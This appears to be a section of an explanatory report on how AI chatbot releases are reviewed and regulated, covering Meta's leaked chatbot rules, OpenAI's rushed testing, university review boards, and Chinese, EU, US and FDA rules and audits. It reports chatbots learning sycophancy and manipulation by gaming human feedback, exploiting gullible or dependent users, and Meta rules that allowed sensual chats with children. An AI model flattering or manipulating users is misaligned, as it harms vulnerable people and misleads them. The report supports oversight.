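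Microsoft defends public testing in general on the grounds that some faults appear only outside the laboratory. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes a Microsoft vice-president, Yusuf Mehdi, as saying, "You can’t build the perfect product in a lab." The Center wanted companies to fully test products and make them safe before they left the laboratory, which may be impossible for a system that people change by talking to it. Mehdi's argument supports testing with the public but does not justify doing so without the board's approval.

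### What did Meta's reviewers approve?

Meta's internal reviewers approved some chatbot rules that the company later disowned. In August 2025 Reuters revealed a document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out what staff and contractors should accept when building and training Meta's chatbots. The rules allowed a chatbot to have romantic or sensual conversations with a child and to praise an eight-year-old's body in affectionate terms, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025) reports that, according to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved the rules.

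Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples involving children were mistakes that conflicted with company policy, and that Meta had removed them. He admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta declined to provide the updated rules and had no comment on another example, which allowed its assistant to argue that black people are less intelligent than white people.

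US Senator Markey wrote to Meta that including the passage on children was "inexplicable" and urged the company to keep minors away from its chatbots altogether. Meta later stopped its chatbots from discussing self-harm and romance with teenagers, according to The Decoder.

Meta's rules gave specific examples of acceptable and unacceptable compliments to a child, so a tester could have checked whether a chatbot obeyed them, but the rules allowed compliments they should have forbidden. Several departments approved the rules, not just engineers. But the document was so long that some approvers may never have read the worst examples, in which case approval by several departments was little better than approval by one. Meta could have had each approver sign for particular passages, and shown the rules on children to parents or child-protection workers, who would probably have objected at once.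 Instead, it removed the passages after Reuters asked about them.

Reviewers also need enough time, and the authority to consider the relevant risk. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch. In April 2025, the month of the HH update, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it assesses before release under its main safety framework. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. An anonymous safety researcher at another organisation thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through the terms of service, partly because the risk is hard to measure before release. Terms of service may be a reasonable way to deal with propaganda, but they can't stop a model from manipulating its own users.

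### Could university review boards do the job?

University review boards have the kind of veto that OpenAI's testers lacked. Under the US Common Rule, an institutional review board has at least five members, including someone who isn't a scientist and someone with no other link to the institution. Members can't vote on their own projects. The board can approve a study, require changes to it or reject it, and can suspend a study that causes unexpected serious harm. University officials can stop a study the board has approved, but can't approve one it has rejected.

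Most company tests never reach such a board. The Common Rule mainly covers research that US federal agencies carry out or fund, and a test meant only to improve one product may not count as research. For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 people to see whether the mix of positive and negative posts affected what they wrote. A researcher at Cornell University helped design the study, but Cornell's board decided it did not need to review the work, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes.

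Even if these boards reviewed chatbots, they would leave out much of what matters, because under the Common Rule they should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings as research risks. A board could protect the 40 volunteers who taught Scout, but it wouldn't normally consider what the finished chatbot might do to the club.

Stanford University began its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to fill this gap. Researchers applying for grants from a major AI programme must describe how their projects could harm society and how they would reduce that harm. A panel from several disciplines comments and may ask for changes, and the researchers can't receive the money until they complete the process. *Ethics and society review* (Bernstein et al., 2021) describes the first year, when the panel examined 41 proposals and most often raised concerns about harm to minority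 groups, the absence of affected people from the research plan, possible misuse, and unrepresentative data.

Of the researchers who took part in surveys and interviews, 58% felt that the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. Their funding depended on the process, and their answers don't show that the finished projects did less harm, but their answers do suggest that the review did more than add paperwork.

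Part of the benefit probably comes from reviewing projects before they start, when teams can still change their plans easily. OpenAI had already built HH when its testers became uneasy. A company could make computing time conditional on review in the same way, so that a team couldn't train a new persona until it had explained what the persona was for and who might be hurt.

### What do the new laws require?

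Hardly any of the laws written for chatbots make a developer wait for permission.

| Rule | In force | Who is covered | What it can do about a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's measures on human-like interaction | 15 July 2026 | Services that offer the public in China ongoing emotional interaction | Requires a safety assessment first, and lets authorities suspend a service |
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | 2 February 2025 | Providers and business users of AI in the EU | Makes some systems illegal, without advance approval |
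| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Listed uses, such as recruitment, and AI in some regulated products | Requires an assessment before sale, often by the provider itself |
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots available in the state | Lets injured people sue afterwards |
| Washington's HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | Operators of companion chatbots available in the state | Lets users sue afterwards |
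| US Federal Trade Commission orders | 11 September 2025 | Seven named companies | Demands information |

China's rules come closest to allowing a release to be blocked. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the rules cover services which imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction. The rules exclude customer service, work assistants, educational tools and ordinary question answering, and probably don't apply to providers based abroad. A general assistant is hard to classify because someone may first use it for spreadsheets and later confide in it every night.

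A provider must assess the safety of its service and report to the provincial internet regulator before launch. It must do so again if new technology significantly changes the service, and when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that the provider has complied before they list the app. But providers assess themselves, the regulator reviews the reports once a year, and Latham & Watkins mention no requirement to wait for the regulator's approval. A provider that misjudged an update as OpenAI misjudged HH might also decide that the change wasn't significant enough to report.

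Some of the duties deal with what users can teach a persona. Article 8 prohibits "excessively catering to users", inducing dependency and damaging their real relationships. It is unclear whether flattery alone breaks this rule or only flattery that also damages users' relationships. Providers need separate consent before training on sensitive personal information in users' chats. Scatter Lab didn't have such consent for the messages used to build Lee Luda. Providers also may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors.

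The measures also require providers to include ethics review in their safety management. Other Chinese rules, issued earlier in 2026, require organisations whose AI work poses ethical risks to set up ethics committees. They also require further review by experts for some work that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health. (Latham & Watkins date these rules to 20 March, but *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) gives 2 April.) Of the laws in the table, China's therefore come closest to the review boards that Miller and colleagues wanted in 2017, although a company's own committee has the usual weaknesses of an internal board.

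In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), Dong and Wang criticise the measures, partly for defining vulnerable groups too simply. The measures give the strongest protections to minors and the elderly. Dong and Wang would also consider people's mental state and require risk testing in advance. Considering mental state fits the experiment by Williams and colleagues, in which models learned to exploit gullible or dependent users of any age. But providers would have to judge their users' mental health, which raises problems of accuracy and privacy.

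The highest fine under the measures is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), roughly a third of the penalty South Korea's privacy regulator imposed on Scatter Lab. A successful company could easily pay that, but an order to stop registering new users or to close the service would be a greater threat.

### Does European law cover learned flattery?

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

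A developer can break this rule without meaning to manipulate anyone, because the Act covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour, not only those that have it as their objective. In its non-binding guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission recognises that a system may learn manipulation by gaming human feedback. The ban probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that called the groom's cruel speech hilarious, because embarrassment at a wedding is unlikely to count as significant harm. It would be much more likely to cover one that persuaded users to stop taking medication.

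Article 5 also bans exploiting vulnerabilities that come from people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Gullibility isn't on that list, so a model that targeted gullible users might break the first ban but not this one.

Article 15 covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Their providers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a recruitment program might recommend mostly men, then learn from the resulting appointments that men are better candidates. A similar loop produces sycophancy, since flattering answers earn high ratings, which train the system to flatter more. But an ordinary AI companion isn't a high-risk system under the Act, so its developer has no duty under Article 15 to prevent this.

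The duties for high-risk systems have also been delayed. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and changed the dates. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

### What can US states and the Federal Trade Commission do?

California's SB 243 defines a companion chatbot by its ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across several interactions. It excludes bots used only for customer service, and some video-game characters and voice assistants. Operators must tell users they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a published protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and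 must take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images.

The law doesn't regulate how a companion learns, so a companion could become more flattering every month and still comply, as long as its operator had the protocol and gave the required notices. Anyone injured by a violation can claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If 10,000 people could each prove one violation and an injury, they could claim at least $10 million in total, over 300 times the highest Chinese fine.

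Washington's governor signed HB 2225 on 24 March 2026. Loring (2026), in *Does Your Chatbot Have Trust Issues?*, explains that the law lets people sue and targets "manipulative engagement techniques", such as imitating a romantic relationship with a minor. Targeting these techniques comes closer to regulating a persona than requiring a reminder does, because it concerns how the chatbot behaves. Loring lists Maine, New Hampshire, New York and Utah among the states with similar laws.

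In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and the developer of Character.AI to explain how they make money from engagement, develop and approve characters, and test for harm before and after release. The orders are part of a study and don't accuse anyone of breaking the law. They require each company to give the FTC an account of its internal approvals, which outside researchers rarely get. Loring adds that the FTC could use its older powers against a company that misleads users about a chatbot's limits or incentives.

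Some of the clearest penalties so far, including those against Scatter Lab, have come from privacy law. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's developer €5 million in 2025, in part because it lacked a valid legal basis for processing users' data and had inadequate age checks. HB 2225 takes effect in January 2027, so nobody can yet judge how it works in court. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, published on 30 November, discusses the EU AI Act without mentioning any penalties under it, though an opinion article would not necessarily list them.

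### Can a regulator approve changes in advance?

Requiring a regulator to approve every monthly version of a companion would delay repairs as well as new faults. But if the regulator approved only the first version, everyone would soon be using a version it had not reviewed. US medical-device law allows a compromise. Since December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had explicit legal authority to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device, which lets the manufacturer make the changes in the plan without applying again.

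FDA guidance divides the plan into three parts. The first describes each intended change. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining and testing the device, and releasing the update, including the results the device must achieve in testing. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect. For example, the manufacturer of a program that finds tumours in scans might get permission to retrain it on images from new scanners, as long as it still finds at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed test. If it finds only 93%, the manufacturer can't release the update under the plan. To use a program approved for adults on children, the manufacturer needs to apply again.

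A similar plan for the companion app with a million users might allow monthly retraining on screened ratings and small changes in tone. Each version would have to pass the same tests as the original release. Its rate of siding with users who are in the wrong could be at most three percentage points higher than the original's, so that small monthly rises couldn't add up unnoticed. The company would need new approval to add memory, start romantic role-play or admit children.

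The EU AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn. Under Article 43, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as a substantial modification, so they don't require a new assessment.

The method is harder to apply to a personality than to a tumour detector. Doctors can usually establish whether a patient had a tumour, but graders disagree about whether a reply was sycophantic. Users also decide for themselves whether a chatbot is a tutor or a romantic partner, whereas a medical device has a stated purpose. A company could also use its plan to justify a bad release. HH did well on the tests OpenAI had chosen, so a plan based on those tests would have allowed its release. The plan would need to cover sycophancy and state that an unresolved objection from the testers also stops a release.

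Therapy chatbots would be the natural place to try this, because their makers claim to treat particular conditions and could compare how different versions affect patients' symptoms. According to Loring, the FDA recognised in November 2025 that "AI therapist" chatbots pose novel risks for regulators to address. A companion chatbot that makes no medical claims may fall outside the FDA's authority, even if lonely people use it much like a therapist.

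### Should outside audits be compulsory?

Belli, who co-founded an ethics team at Twitter, argues for outside audits because the EU AI Act and SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, mostly rely on companies to assess themselves. The company chooses the method, runs the test and defines what counts as harm. Outsiders can collect public data to study what a social network recommends, but only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation.

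Companies can withdraw voluntary access at any time. Belli recalls that Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising in 2021, and that Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle in 2024. He points to EU food law as a better model, in which the law defines what is safe, businesses document their procedures, and public authorities take samples.

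A chatbot is harder to test than a sample of milk, though. Laboratories agree on how to count bacteria, but the three psychiatrists in the Stanford study often disagreed about a chatbot's replies. An annual audit would also miss most versions a company like Cursor releases. Auditors might have to read people's confessions to do the job properly. A company that pays for its own audit can look for a lenient auditor, and a small developer might not be able to afford an audit.

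A badly designed audit requirement can achieve very little, as New York City's law on hiring software shows. Since 2023, employers there have had to get an independent bias audit before using certain automated tools, and publish a summary. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The others weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it applies only to tools that play a large enough part in decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. A law on chatbot audits could avoid this loophole by applying to every companion app above a certain number of users.

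An earlier version of SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, would have required regular third-party audits of operators' compliance, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. The audits would mainly have checked that a chatbot gave the right notices and had a suicide protocol. To detect learned sycophancy, auditors would also have needed the law to set a test for it.

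A narrower audit would address several of the objections. The auditor would check whether the company ran the tests it promised on the version it released, and whether anyone overruled an objection, without having to judge whether a persona is good. It could repeat a few tests without warning, using its own accounts with weeks of invented chat history, so it would need few real users' conversations. A public body could choose the auditor and charge large companies for the audits. With access to the release records, the auditor could have discovered that OpenAI had no sycophancy test for HH and that some of its testers thought the model felt slightly off.
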